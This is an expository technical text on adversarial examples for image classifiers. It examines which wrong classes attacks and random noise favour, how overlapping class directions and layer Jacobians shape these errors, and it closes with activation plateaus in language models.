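The preference weakens when the attack must make the classifier more confident in the wrong class. On AlexNet, the method recovered the original class for 15.80% of pictures when the gradient sign attack only had to cause an error. The share fell to 8.29% when the attack also had to give the wrong class a probability above 0.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack often can't reach such a high probability for its usual target class and ends up in another one.

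Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied perturbations that transfer, meaning that they fool a network other than the one they were computed on. They used seven networks and 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly, and collected 289,244 transferring examples. About 71% of these landed in one of the clean picture's top five classes, and 59.6% in the top three. The correct class takes first place, which leaves only four and two wrong classes, respectively, out of 999. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 74.6%, but the difference hardly matters here.)

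The new labels were often closely related to the old ones. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% received another canine label. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so an even spread across classes would give about 13%. For birds, which have 59 classes, 71.4% received another bird label, compared with about 6% for an even spread.

These results show which classes a network assigns to perturbed images when the attacker didn't use that network's gradients. They don't show how an untargeted attack arrives at its class, because these attacks aimed at a selected class on the first network. On the other network, the perturbation may act partly like noise, and the prediction still tends to change to a class that was already likely. However, the perturbations were quite large. PGD could change each pixel by up to 38/255 of the brightness range, compared with 8/255 in the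 dog and cat experiment.

The targets on MNIST are easier to inspect because it has only ten classes. Zheng, Lee and colleagues ran 40 steps of untargeted PGD with a limit of 0.3 per pixel in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The table gives the shares of the misclassified pictures of each digit, next to the most common wrong label in Wei and colleagues' one-step experiment from the first section.

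| True digit | Most frequent wrong label, 40 steps | Next most frequent, 40 steps | Most frequent, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (39.3%) | 2 (22.8%) | 5 |
| 1 | 7 (33.0%) | 4 (23.7%) | 8 |
| 2 | 7 (26.0%) | 3 (25.0%) | 5 |
| 3 | 5 (77.0%) | 7 (8.4%) | 5 |
| 4 | 9 (53.5%) | 8 (10.5%) | 8 |
| 5 | 9 (39.1%) | 3 (38.6%) | 8 |
| 6 | 5 (65.8%) | 0 (13.8%) | 8 |
| 7 | 3 (39.3%) | 9 (22.5%) | 8 |
| 8 | 3 (38.0%) | 5 (24.1%) | 5 |
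| 9 | 4 (47.5%) | 8 (19.2%) | 2 |

Only 3 has the same most common wrong class in both experiments. With each true digit weighted equally, 8 received about 30% of the errors in the one-step experiment but only 9% in the 40-step experiment, where 5 received the most, at 20%. The networks were different, so the attack may not fully explain the change. Still, a single large step can carry a picture far past the first boundary, while an attack with many small steps can recompute its direction along the way. Most of the 40-step pairings of a digit with its most common wrong class, such as 4 and 9, also look sensible to a person. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the attack can more easily turn a digit into one that reuses most of its strokes, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

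The preferences aren't always mutual. The network labeled 65.8% of the misclassified 6s as 5, but only 11.5% of the misclassified 5s as 6. It labeled almost 78% of the misclassified 5s as 9 or 3. Two classes can be close without being each other's preferred target, because other classes may be even closer to one of them.

### When attacks and noise favor the same class

Near a given picture, a small change δ to the pixels shifts the last hidden layer by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that says how fast each activation changes with each pixel. The gap between the logits of j and i then changes by

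(w_j − w_i)·Jδ = a_j·δ, where a_j = Jᵀ(w_j − w_i).

The vector a_j has one entry per pixel, which says how much brightening that pixel helps class j against class i. If the margin over j is m_j, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary with j points along a_j, and its Euclidean length is

r_j = m_j/‖a_j‖.

This is the distance that DeepFool recomputes at each step.

By the crossing formula from the previous section, isotropic noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel has probability Φ(−r_j/σ) of carrying the picture over the boundary with class j. This probability is highest for the class with the smallest r_j. As long as the network is close to linear around the picture, a minimal attack and weak random noise therefore favor the same wrong class.

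A minimal attack favors the class with the nearest boundary more strongly than noise does. If two boundaries are almost equally close, the attack always crosses the nearer one, while moderate noise causes errors across both.

### When their favorites differ

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel instead of the Euclidean length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the distance to the boundary is then m_j divided by the sum of the absolute values of a_j's entries. This favors classes whose evidence is spread over many pixels.

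Suppose a picture has four pixels and its margins over classes B and C are both 1. Let a_B = (1, 0, 0, 0) and a_C = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). These vectors have Euclidean lengths 1 and 0.8, so B is 1 unit away and C is 1.25 units away. Weak Gaussian noise and a minimal Euclidean attack therefore both favor B. The absolute values of the entries add up to 1 for B and 1.6 for C, so an attacker who can change every pixel needs a change of 1 per pixel to reach B but only 0.625 to reach C.

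Attacks that follow the loss can also reach a different wrong class than noise does, because the loss gradient weights rival classes by probability, not by distance. Suppose a picture of a cat has a margin of 3 over "dog" and 5 over "truck", and that a_dog and a_truck are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. The dog boundary is then 3 units away and the truck boundary 2.5, so weak noise crosses the truck boundary more often, about 4.6 times as often at σ = 1. But "dog" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "truck", so the loss gradient points mostly toward "dog". A step in that direction crosses the dog boundary after 3.1 units, when the truck logit is still 3.4 below the cat logit.

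The length of a_j also matters. When the vectors a_j are at right angles, the logit of class j gains on the cat's at a rate proportional to p_j‖a_j‖², which is 7.4 for "dog" and 4 for "truck". If the margin over "truck" were 4 instead of 5, "dog" would be only 2.7 times as likely as "truck", and the same attack would reach "truck" first. A loss-based attack and a minimal one tend to reach the same class when the vectors a_j have similar lengths, and can reach different classes when the lengths differ a lot.

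### Why random noise has to be so much longer

A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The squared components of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and the component along a_j is typically about 1/√d in size. Random noise therefore needs a length of around r√d to move a distance r along a_j. For CIFAR10 pictures, d = 3,072 and the factor √d is about 55. Even at this length, isotropic noise crosses a flat boundary at distance r only about 16% of the time.

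Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a more general version of this result. If an attacker picks the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, and the classifier has flat boundaries, the perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted minimum. When m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random and still dangerous if the attacker controls a small part of it.

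The extra length also makes noise and attacks less likely to lead to the same class. The network may have to be roughly linear over a distance r for an attack, but over 55r for noise. Fawzi and colleagues extend their theorem to curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the ball's radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report that their estimates were very accurate for real deep networks. If the boundaries do bend, a class that is slightly farther away in the attack's direction can be closer in most other directions and receive more of the noise errors. Even without curvature, noise strong enough to cause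 frequent errors can favor a different class, as the previous section showed.

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, January 2026) compared attacks on ResNet-50 with random perturbations of the same size, on ImageNet and CIFAR10. In the random test, a picture counted as misclassified if any one of up to 700,000 perturbations changed its label. Even so, random perturbations caused far fewer errors than the attacks did, except when the perturbations were large.

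Rossolini also tested noise biased slightly toward an attack's direction. For ImageNet pictures, the cosine between this noise and the attack averaged about 0.05, where 0 is typical of pure noise and 1 would be the attack's exact direction. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, 20-step PGD made ResNet-50 misclassify every picture, while noise biased toward PGD's direction caused errors 3.1% of the time. The one-step gradient sign method caused errors on 90.9% of the pictures, and noise biased toward its direction caused errors 14.4% of the time. The cruder attack seems to find broader regions of error, so its direction may be a better guide to the effects of random noise.

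These error rates don't show whether attacks and noise sent the pictures to the same classes. A comparison of the wrong classes would also have to account for attacks and noise fooling different pictures. When the noise leaned only very slightly toward an attack, the pictures it often fooled were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, whereas PGD fooled nearly all the pictures. The tables of wrong classes for noise and attack could therefore differ even if both most often produced the same wrong class on each picture, because the noise table would cover mostly low-confidence pictures.

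## How overlap between class directions shapes an attack

A push toward one class usually changes the logits of other classes, because the classes' weight vectors partly point the same way. An attack aimed at one wrong class can therefore result in a different one. The amount of overlap depends partly on how much a layer has to represent.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers often describe a hidden activation as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "has fur", with its own direction v_k in activation space. If feature k is present with strength s_k, then

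h = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + … + s_M v_M.

A layer with p dimensions can have at most p mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than p features, so some of their directions must overlap. Such a representation can work well because most features are absent from most inputs.

To measure how strongly feature j is present, a later layer takes the dot product of h with v_j. If every direction has length 1, the result is

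v_j·h = s_j + Σ_{k≠j} s_k (v_j·v_k).

The first term is the true strength of feature j, and the sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum stays small, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels it. An attacker can overwhelm that bias by slightly raising many overlapping features (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*). If fifty features each overlap with v_j by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature to the readout of feature j, or 0.5 in total.

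Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were absent. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, which agrees with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. But the amount of superposition wasn't the only factor. Vulnerability dropped when features paired up in opposite directions, and networks trained on attacked inputs were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to exploit than others. In a classifier, the pattern also affects which wrong class an attack can reach with the smallest change to the input.

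### The best push toward a class

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the effect of overlap in a linear network with an artificial task. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the inputs into a hidden layer h = W_e x, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes. The last layer then computes z_c = w_c·h for each class c.

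Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that most raises class j relative to class i is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_j − w_i).

This is the vector a_j from the previous section, with W_e as the Jacobian because the network is linear.

The entry of this vector for an input of class c is v_c·(w_j − w_i), where v_c is that input's column of W_e. In the trained networks v_c was close to w_c, so the entry is roughly w_c·w_j − w_c·w_i. The best attack therefore also changes inputs of classes other than i and j. It raises an input whose class overlaps more with j than with i, lowers one whose class overlaps more with i, and leaves an input unchanged if its class overlaps equally with both.

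An example adapted from the paper's appendix has three classes, one input per class and two hidden dimensions. Let v_1 = w_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = w_2 = (0, 1) and v_3 = w_3 = (0.71, 0.71), so class 3's direction is halfway between the other two. The input (1, 0, 0) gives logits of 1, 0 and 0.71, and the network correctly returns class 1.

The best push toward class 2 is proportional to (−1, 1, 0). It lowers the first input by some amount s and raises the second by the same amount, so the logits become 1 − s, s and 0.71. The push leaves the class 3 logit unchanged, but the network returns class 3 once s passes 0.29 because the class 1 logit has fallen below 0.71. The network returns class 2 only when s passes 0.71, and by then the second input is larger than the first, so class 2 is the right answer.

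The most effective perturbation toward class 3 is proportional to (−0.29, 0.71, 0.29), so it increases class 2's input the most. The label changes to class 3 when the input reaches about (0.87, 0.31, 0.13), after a perturbation of length 0.36, even though class 3's input is still the smallest of the three. With three hidden dimensions and perpendicular class directions, reaching either wrong class would take a perturbation of length 0.71, which would make that class's input equal to class 1's.

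The chance that random noise on the inputs changes the predicted class depends on the same distances. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per input, class 3 overtakes class 1 in 3.7% of cases and class 2 does so in 0.02%. Without overlap, both figures would be 0.02%. By symmetry, inputs of class 2 are also most easily misclassified as class 3, which makes class 3 a common target.

The best attack depends on how the class directions are arranged as well as on the lack of space. If v_3 and w_3 are (0.71, −0.71) instead, the smallest change that causes an error on the input (0, 1, 0) has length 0.50 and leads to class 1, while reaching class 3 takes a change of length 0.68. Stevinson and colleagues use these two layouts to show that networks with equally compressed layers can have different best attacks. The distances show that the nearest wrong class can differ too.

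### Tests on the artificial task

Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks and attacked them with untargeted PGD. They counted an attack as successful only if the label changed while the correct answer, recomputed from the sums, stayed the same. The average cosine between the attacks and the predicted direction was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions, it was 0.00. Adding a ReLU and biases to the last layer left the results for the two larger networks unchanged. An attack that doesn't use gradients aligned less closely, with a cosine of 0.55 for 90 classes.

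The formula needs both a source class and a target class, so these cosines can confirm the direction it predicts between the two classes but not which target class an attack will reach. A high cosine is also unsurprising in a linear network, because when one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, the loss gradient points almost directly toward that class.

The tests that varied the compression are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested. The table gives the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

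| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, presumably because they include inputs that the network got wrong before the attack. Moving right along a row adds classes as well as compression, and more classes mean more boundaries to cross. But the number of classes can't fully explain the results, because eight classes in two dimensions left 11.1% of inputs correct, while ten classes in five dimensions left 87.2%.

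In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. As the formula predicts, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. This is the closest the synthetic experiments come to a result about a particular class, but it concerns which inputs an attack changes. The researchers don't report whether attacks reached the perpendicular class less often.

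The data can also determine the arrangement. When features often occur together, training tends to place them where they interfere less. Stevinson and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starts on three kinds of data, and tested how often an attack computed on one network also fooled another:

| Training data | Similarity of the class layouts (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
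|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs that occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Each class tends to occur with its neighbors in a fixed cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

They also prove that two networks have the same best attack directions if one layout is a rotation of the other. A rotation changes no dot products, so it leaves every W_eᵀ(w_j − w_i) and the distances to the boundaries unchanged. If the data fix the layout, retrained networks should therefore share their preferred targets, whereas with independent inputs the targets should vary with the random start.

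### Side effects in image classifiers

For real pictures, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They placed a narrow linear layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack from class i to class j, they computed two numbers for every class c:

- The predicted effect, w_c·(w_j − w_i), which depends only on the last layer's weights.
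- The observed effect, which is how much the perturbation changes the logit of c according to the network's gradient at the clean picture.

They then calculated the correlation between the two across classes. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", consistent with the overlaps between class directions.

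The calculation leaves out the source and target classes because the predicted effect is by construction negative for the source and positive for the target, so including them would inflate the correlation. A high correlation therefore means that the weights predict an attack's side effects on the other classes, but not necessarily which class the attack reaches.

The table shows the results for CIFAR10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between pairs of class weight vectors, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

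| Bottleneck width | Correlation | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at a width of 20 to 0.34 at a width of 100. The low accuracy of the narrowest CIFAR-10 network doesn't explain the trend, because the correlation also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33, in ResNet-50 networks that had the same bottlenecks but kept clean accuracies of 94.5% or more.

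The overlap of 0.12 at a width of 10 almost exactly matches a symmetric layout of ten classes, where the cosine between any two class directions is about −0.11. In that layout, every bystander class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so w_c·(w_j − w_i) is zero and there are no side effects to predict. The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with side effects requiring uneven overlap. At a width of 100, the overlap was 0.06, well above the 0.01 of a symmetric layout, and the correlation stayed higher.

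Part of the trend may come from the width of the bottleneck itself. The observed effect on class c is w_c·Jδ, where J is the Jacobian from the pixels to the bottleneck, so the correlation depends on how closely Jδ lines up with w_j − w_i. Random directions tend to line up more closely in fewer dimensions, with an average absolute cosine of 0.64 in two dimensions and about 0.26 in ten.

These side effects can also appear without a built-in bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR10 transformers with the full 384 dimensions and different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. As they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

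The last column of the CIFAR10 table is harder to reconcile with the idea that overlap in the last layer makes these networks vulnerable. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 cut the overlap by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of the pictures each network classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack fell from 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range, and conclude that a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. That seems right, but the same figures suggest that something other than last-layer overlap makes the attacks succeed. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

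The paper also says that these geometric arrangements can be used to predict "class-specific susceptibility", but it doesn't report how often attacks reached each wrong class. Its indirect evidence is that CIFAR10 transformers trained from different random starts had very similar patterns of overlap, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and that similar classes such as cat and dog lay closer together. Such similar overlap would favor the same wrong classes when the network is retrained.

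An experiment in the appendix suggests that this stability has a limit. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had already trained on about 15 million other images, and it classified CIFAR10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order changed from one random start to the next. The researchers suggest that the usual arrangement reflects which classes a network has difficulty distinguishing, and that it loses its structure when all the classes are easy to distinguish. If ten classes sit evenly around a circle in a two-dimensional bottleneck, each still has two close neighbors. Attacks would probably favor those neighbors, but which classes are neighbors would change with each retrained network.

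### Reading a compressed direction

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that a network bases its decision on a small part of the difference between two classes, and that an attacker only has to change that part.

Suppose each input is x = z_1(10, 0) + z_2(3, 1), where z_1 and z_2 are each +1 or −1 and the label is z_2. A linear network whose score doesn't depend on z_1 must ignore movement along (10, 0), so it can use only the second coordinate of x, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. An attacker can fool this network by shifting the second coordinate toward 0 by slightly more than 1. The nearest points of opposite classes are 6.3 apart, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest data point tolerates any perturbation shorter than about 3.2. The ratio of 1 to 3.2, about 0.32, is the cosine of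 the angle between (3, 1) and the direction the linear network uses.

The main theorem extends this to d dimensions. Each input is x = Az, where A is a d × d matrix of random Gaussian numbers and z is a list of d values of +1 or −1, the last of which is the label. With high probability, points of opposite classes are at least a constant times √d apart. If a linear network outputs exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, on all 2^d points, its output must not change along the first d − 1 columns of A. The last column has a length of about √d, but the network can use only the part perpendicular to all the other columns, which typically has a length of about 1 however large d is. A perturbation of roughly constant size is therefore enough to change the network's label, while the size needed to change the nearest-point classifier's label grows with √d.

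The theorem's assumptions are strong, since it covers only linear networks, random data and exact output values. Gao and colleagues prove a version for nonlinear networks, but it holds only in a small region where the network is nearly linear. They also compare the straight path from an input to the nearest point of another class with the path of a gradient-following attack. The attack's path is shorter because the gradient usually makes a wide angle with the straight path, though they assume that the gradient has a similar length along both paths.

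The experiments are small. In 18 linear networks with 12 inputs that had learned close to the expected direction, the predicted cosine averaged 0.33 and the measured one 0.36. These averages exclude two other networks that also had perfect training accuracy, because those had learned a different direction. In another experiment, part of the upper stroke of five handwritten 7s was erased until a network labeled them 1. Half the distance between the original and the edited picture served as an estimate of the change a person would need to see a different digit. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that estimate. The path calculation came close for four pictures but predicted 35% instead of 82% for the fifth.

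The ImageNet test used four pictures of English springers, with Afghan hounds as the target. The attacks needed 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest hound picture, and the predictions ranged from 3% to 8%. This comparison is weak evidence for compression, because the pixel difference between two photographs of dogs includes the background, pose and lighting, and a good classifier should ignore most of that difference. *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument under a more cautious title.

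### Where the two explanations agree and differ

The two explanations lead to the same attack for a chosen pair of classes in a linear network. Gao and colleagues multiply all the layers to get one vector per class in the input space, and the smallest successful perturbation points along the difference between the two classes' vectors. With a single encoder layer, this difference is W_eᵀ(w_j − w_i).

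The two explanations differ on where the vulnerability comes from. In the explanation based on superposition, the layer has too few dimensions, so the network's class scores contain interference. In the example with two features, the layer has enough dimensions for both, but the features (10, 0) and (3, 1) overlap because they point in similar directions. The network removes the resulting interference by using a direction perpendicular to the first feature, which leaves only a small part of the second. An attacker can exploit either the interference in the first case or the weak remaining signal in the second.

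Widening a layer should help in the first case and do little in the second. The CIFAR10 transformers' accuracy under attack stayed flat, which fits the second case better, but the experiment changed only the last bottleneck, and earlier layers could also have features in superposition. Gorton and Lewis found some indirect evidence of this in ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations into a larger set of features with few active at a time, on several of its layers. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the ResNet had trained on attacked pictures, which would make sense if such training reduces superposition. Pictures attacked with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures in the last group of layers. Gorton and Lewis couldn't vary superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much of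 the vulnerability it causes.

Counting how often errors land in each wrong class would test more directly for preferred targets. An experimenter could make one class direction perpendicular to the others, as Stevinson and colleagues did, and record how often attacks and random noise reach that class before and after the change. If overlap makes a class a preferred target, its share of the errors should fall. If feature compression is the cause, errors should instead go to classes for which the network uses only a small part of the difference from the source class. Testing this would require a table of errors and, for every pair of classes, the angle between a_j and the actual difference between the classes. Neither group has published such a comparison.

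## How layers amplify noise in some directions and damp it in others

Even noise that is equally strong in every pixel can be concentrated in a few directions by the time it reaches the last hidden layer. This makes the classifier more likely to pick a particular wrong class only if the boundary with that class lies in one of those directions.

### The shape of the noise after a layer

Let J again be the Jacobian, this time from the pixels to any hidden layer. If small noise has variance s² in every pixel and no correlations between pixels, its covariance at the hidden layer is roughly

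s² J Jᵀ.

The singular value decomposition of J describes the shape of this noise. It consists of perpendicular unit directions v_1, v_2, … at the input, matching directions u_1, u_2, … at the hidden layer, and stretching factors σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, called singular values. J maps each v_k to σ_k u_k, so the noise has standard deviation sσ_k along u_k. A round cloud of noise at the input becomes a cloud stretched most along u_1 at the hidden layer.

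Suppose this is the last hidden layer, the margin over class j is m, and n = w_j − w_i. The crossing formula becomes

P(j overtakes i) = Φ(−m / (s√(Σ_k σ_k² (n·u_k)²))).

A large singular value helps class j only if n has a sizeable component along that u_k. (The sum under the root is the squared length of a_j, the vector that gave the attack distances earlier.)

If a layer has two dimensions and singular values 4 and 0.5, and s is 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 2 along u_1 and 0.25 along u_2. The table lists four possible boundaries by the direction of the shortest path to each.

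| Direction of the boundary | Distance | Noise in that direction | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u_1 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Along u_2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 10° away from u_2, toward u_1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Along u_1, but farther away | 12 | 2 | 0.0000001% |

The first boundary is four times as far away as the second, but the noise crosses it about 700 times as often. The third boundary differs from the second only by a 10° tilt, but the noise crosses it about 300 times as often because part of the stretched direction now points across it. In the last row the noise is just as stretched, but the boundary is so far away that the noise still rarely crosses it. If moving along u_1 raises every logit by the same amount, there is no boundary in that direction, and the label never changes, however large σ_1 is.

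The noise is also as likely to move along −u_1 as along u_1. If one rival class lies 4 units away along u_1 and another lies 4 units away along −u_1, each gets half of these errors. A singular value measures how much a direction matters, but not which way along it the noise moves or which class the errors fall into.

### Why injected noise fades

A layer can stretch some noise and still make the noise as a whole less important, as long as it stretches the signal more. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, worked this out for a single weight matrix M. They add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation in each coordinate equals the length of the signal x. After the layer, the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the signal is

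(σ_1² + σ_2² + …)‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

If a layer has singular values of 4 and 0.5, their squares sum to 16.25. Before the layer, the noise-to-signal ratio is 2, the number of dimensions. The layer multiplies a signal along v_1 by 4, which lowers the ratio to 16.25/16, or about 1. It halves a signal along v_2, which raises the ratio to 16.25/0.25 = 65.

In trained networks, signals seem to line up with the directions that the layers amplify strongly, so noise shrinks relative to the signal. Arora and colleagues trained VGG-19, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR10, then injected Gaussian noise into various layers. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's normal input, and its relative size fell rapidly over the layers that followed. Signals lined up with the strongly amplified directions much better than in a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer on. In a smaller network,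 the alignment was worse after training on randomly shuffled labels than after training on the correct ones.

This damping protects a network more in some directions than in others. Noise along the directions that carry the signal grows as much as the signal does, and only the rest fades. The noise that survives many layers should therefore lie mostly in the directions the network uses to make its decision. That would favor errors toward particular wrong classes, but Arora and colleagues measured the length of the surviving noise, not its direction.

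### What attacks find that random noise misses

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) followed both kinds of perturbation through residual networks. Each unit adds a correction R(x) to its input x and then applies a ReLU. In directions where the correction barely changes and the ReLU leaves the sum as it is, the unit passes a perturbation on unchanged, which corresponds to a singular value of 1. In the two networks they studied, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR10, most singular values were 1. Both networks have three stages, and whole stages, unlike single units, had a few very large singular values.

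The researchers computed attacks with the fast gradient sign method, kept those that caused errors, and scaled random noise to the same length. Both mostly grew in the first two stages, although the attacks grew faster. In the third stage, the random noise shrank, while the attacks grew sharply in the last few units. Those units had fewer singular values above 1 than earlier ones, but the attacks still grew because, unlike the random noise, they had lined up with the input direction that has the largest singular value in the final unit.

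The singular values hardly changed from picture to picture, but Rothauge and colleagues didn't compare the singular vectors. Two pictures can have the same stretching factors in different directions. The experiment explains why attacks are so much more effective than noise of the same length, but it doesn't show whether different pictures share their weak directions.

Evidence for shared directions comes from the curvature of decision boundaries. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found the nearest boundary point for each of 100 CIFAR10 training pictures and computed the directions in which the boundary bends most at that point. They extracted the directions most shared across the 100 pictures. Near 1,000 other pictures, the boundary also bent much more along the leading shared directions than along random ones, and it was almost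 flat in most other directions.

The first 200 shared directions span a subspace with 6.5% of the input's 3,072 dimensions. LeNet, a small image classifier, changed its label much more often under noise inside this subspace than under noise of the same length outside it. The table shows the fraction of each perturbation's length that lay in the subspace, for LeNet and a second network, NiN, where 1 means entirely inside.

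| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two pictures | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise matches chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.25. Squaring the attacks' values shows that 36% to 41% of their squared length lay in the subspace, which has only 6.5% of the dimensions. If LeNet's boundaries were flat, noise inside the subspace would typically move a picture about three times as far toward the nearest boundary as noise of the same length outside it.

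If pictures from many classes share weak directions, the same pattern of pixels could disturb them and push them toward the same wrong class. It could also push them toward different wrong classes, turning a cat into a dog and a truck into a car. Fawzi and colleagues counted the changed labels but didn't report the new ones, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

### Building a perturbation from the most stretched direction

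Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used this stretching to build an attack. They chose a hidden layer and searched for a single perturbation ε that changes the layer's output as much as possible across a batch of 64 pictures. They stacked the 64 Jacobians into one tall matrix J and maximized ‖Jε‖_q under a limit on the largest entry of ε. If both Jε and ε were measured by Euclidean length, the solution would be v_1, the input direction with the largest singular value. Their method generalizes the standard way to find v_1, which is to repeatedly multiply a vector by J and then Jᵀ, rescaling each time.

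This calculation uses neither class labels nor logits, but the resulting patterns changed the predicted labels of up to 60% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures while altering each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each pattern is a universal perturbation, which the next section covers.

| Layer used | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, labels changed | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, labels changed |
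|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Third block, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Third block, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third block, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gave the most effective pattern, though layers are only loosely comparable because their units and sizes differ. VGG-16 has the larger singular value in all four rows, yet the best pattern against VGG-19 had a higher fooling rate than the best one against VGG-16. This doesn't fit Khrulkov and Oseledets' suggestion that networks with larger singular values are generally easier to fool. Stretching a hidden layer's output evidently causes errors, but the number of errors also depends on how later layers transform the change.

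Their examples also suggest that one highly stretched direction can lead to several classes. The same pattern made VGG-19 label a picture of mashed potato as a flatworm, a flagpole as a letter opener, and a coffee mug as a candle. A few pictures can't rule out a preference for particular classes, and the paper doesn't count how often each new label appears. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by limiting how many entries of the perturbation can be nonzero.

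### Plateaus and sharp boundaries in language models

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it predicts the next token in a text. The last layer, the unembedding, has one weight vector per token. The layers before it each add their output to the same running vector, called the residual stream.

These models often respond very little to small changes in the residual stream. Researchers call a region where this happens an activation plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the edges of plateaus by moving in a straight line from one real activation to another. They recorded two prompts' activations, A and B, after the first layer, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. They then measured how far the final layer's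 output had moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively. For pairs like this, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, then leveled off. The logit difference between the two top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump was a change of predicted class. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues think such pairs lie in the same stable region.

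They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights had no jumps, so the plateaus aren't just a result of the architecture.

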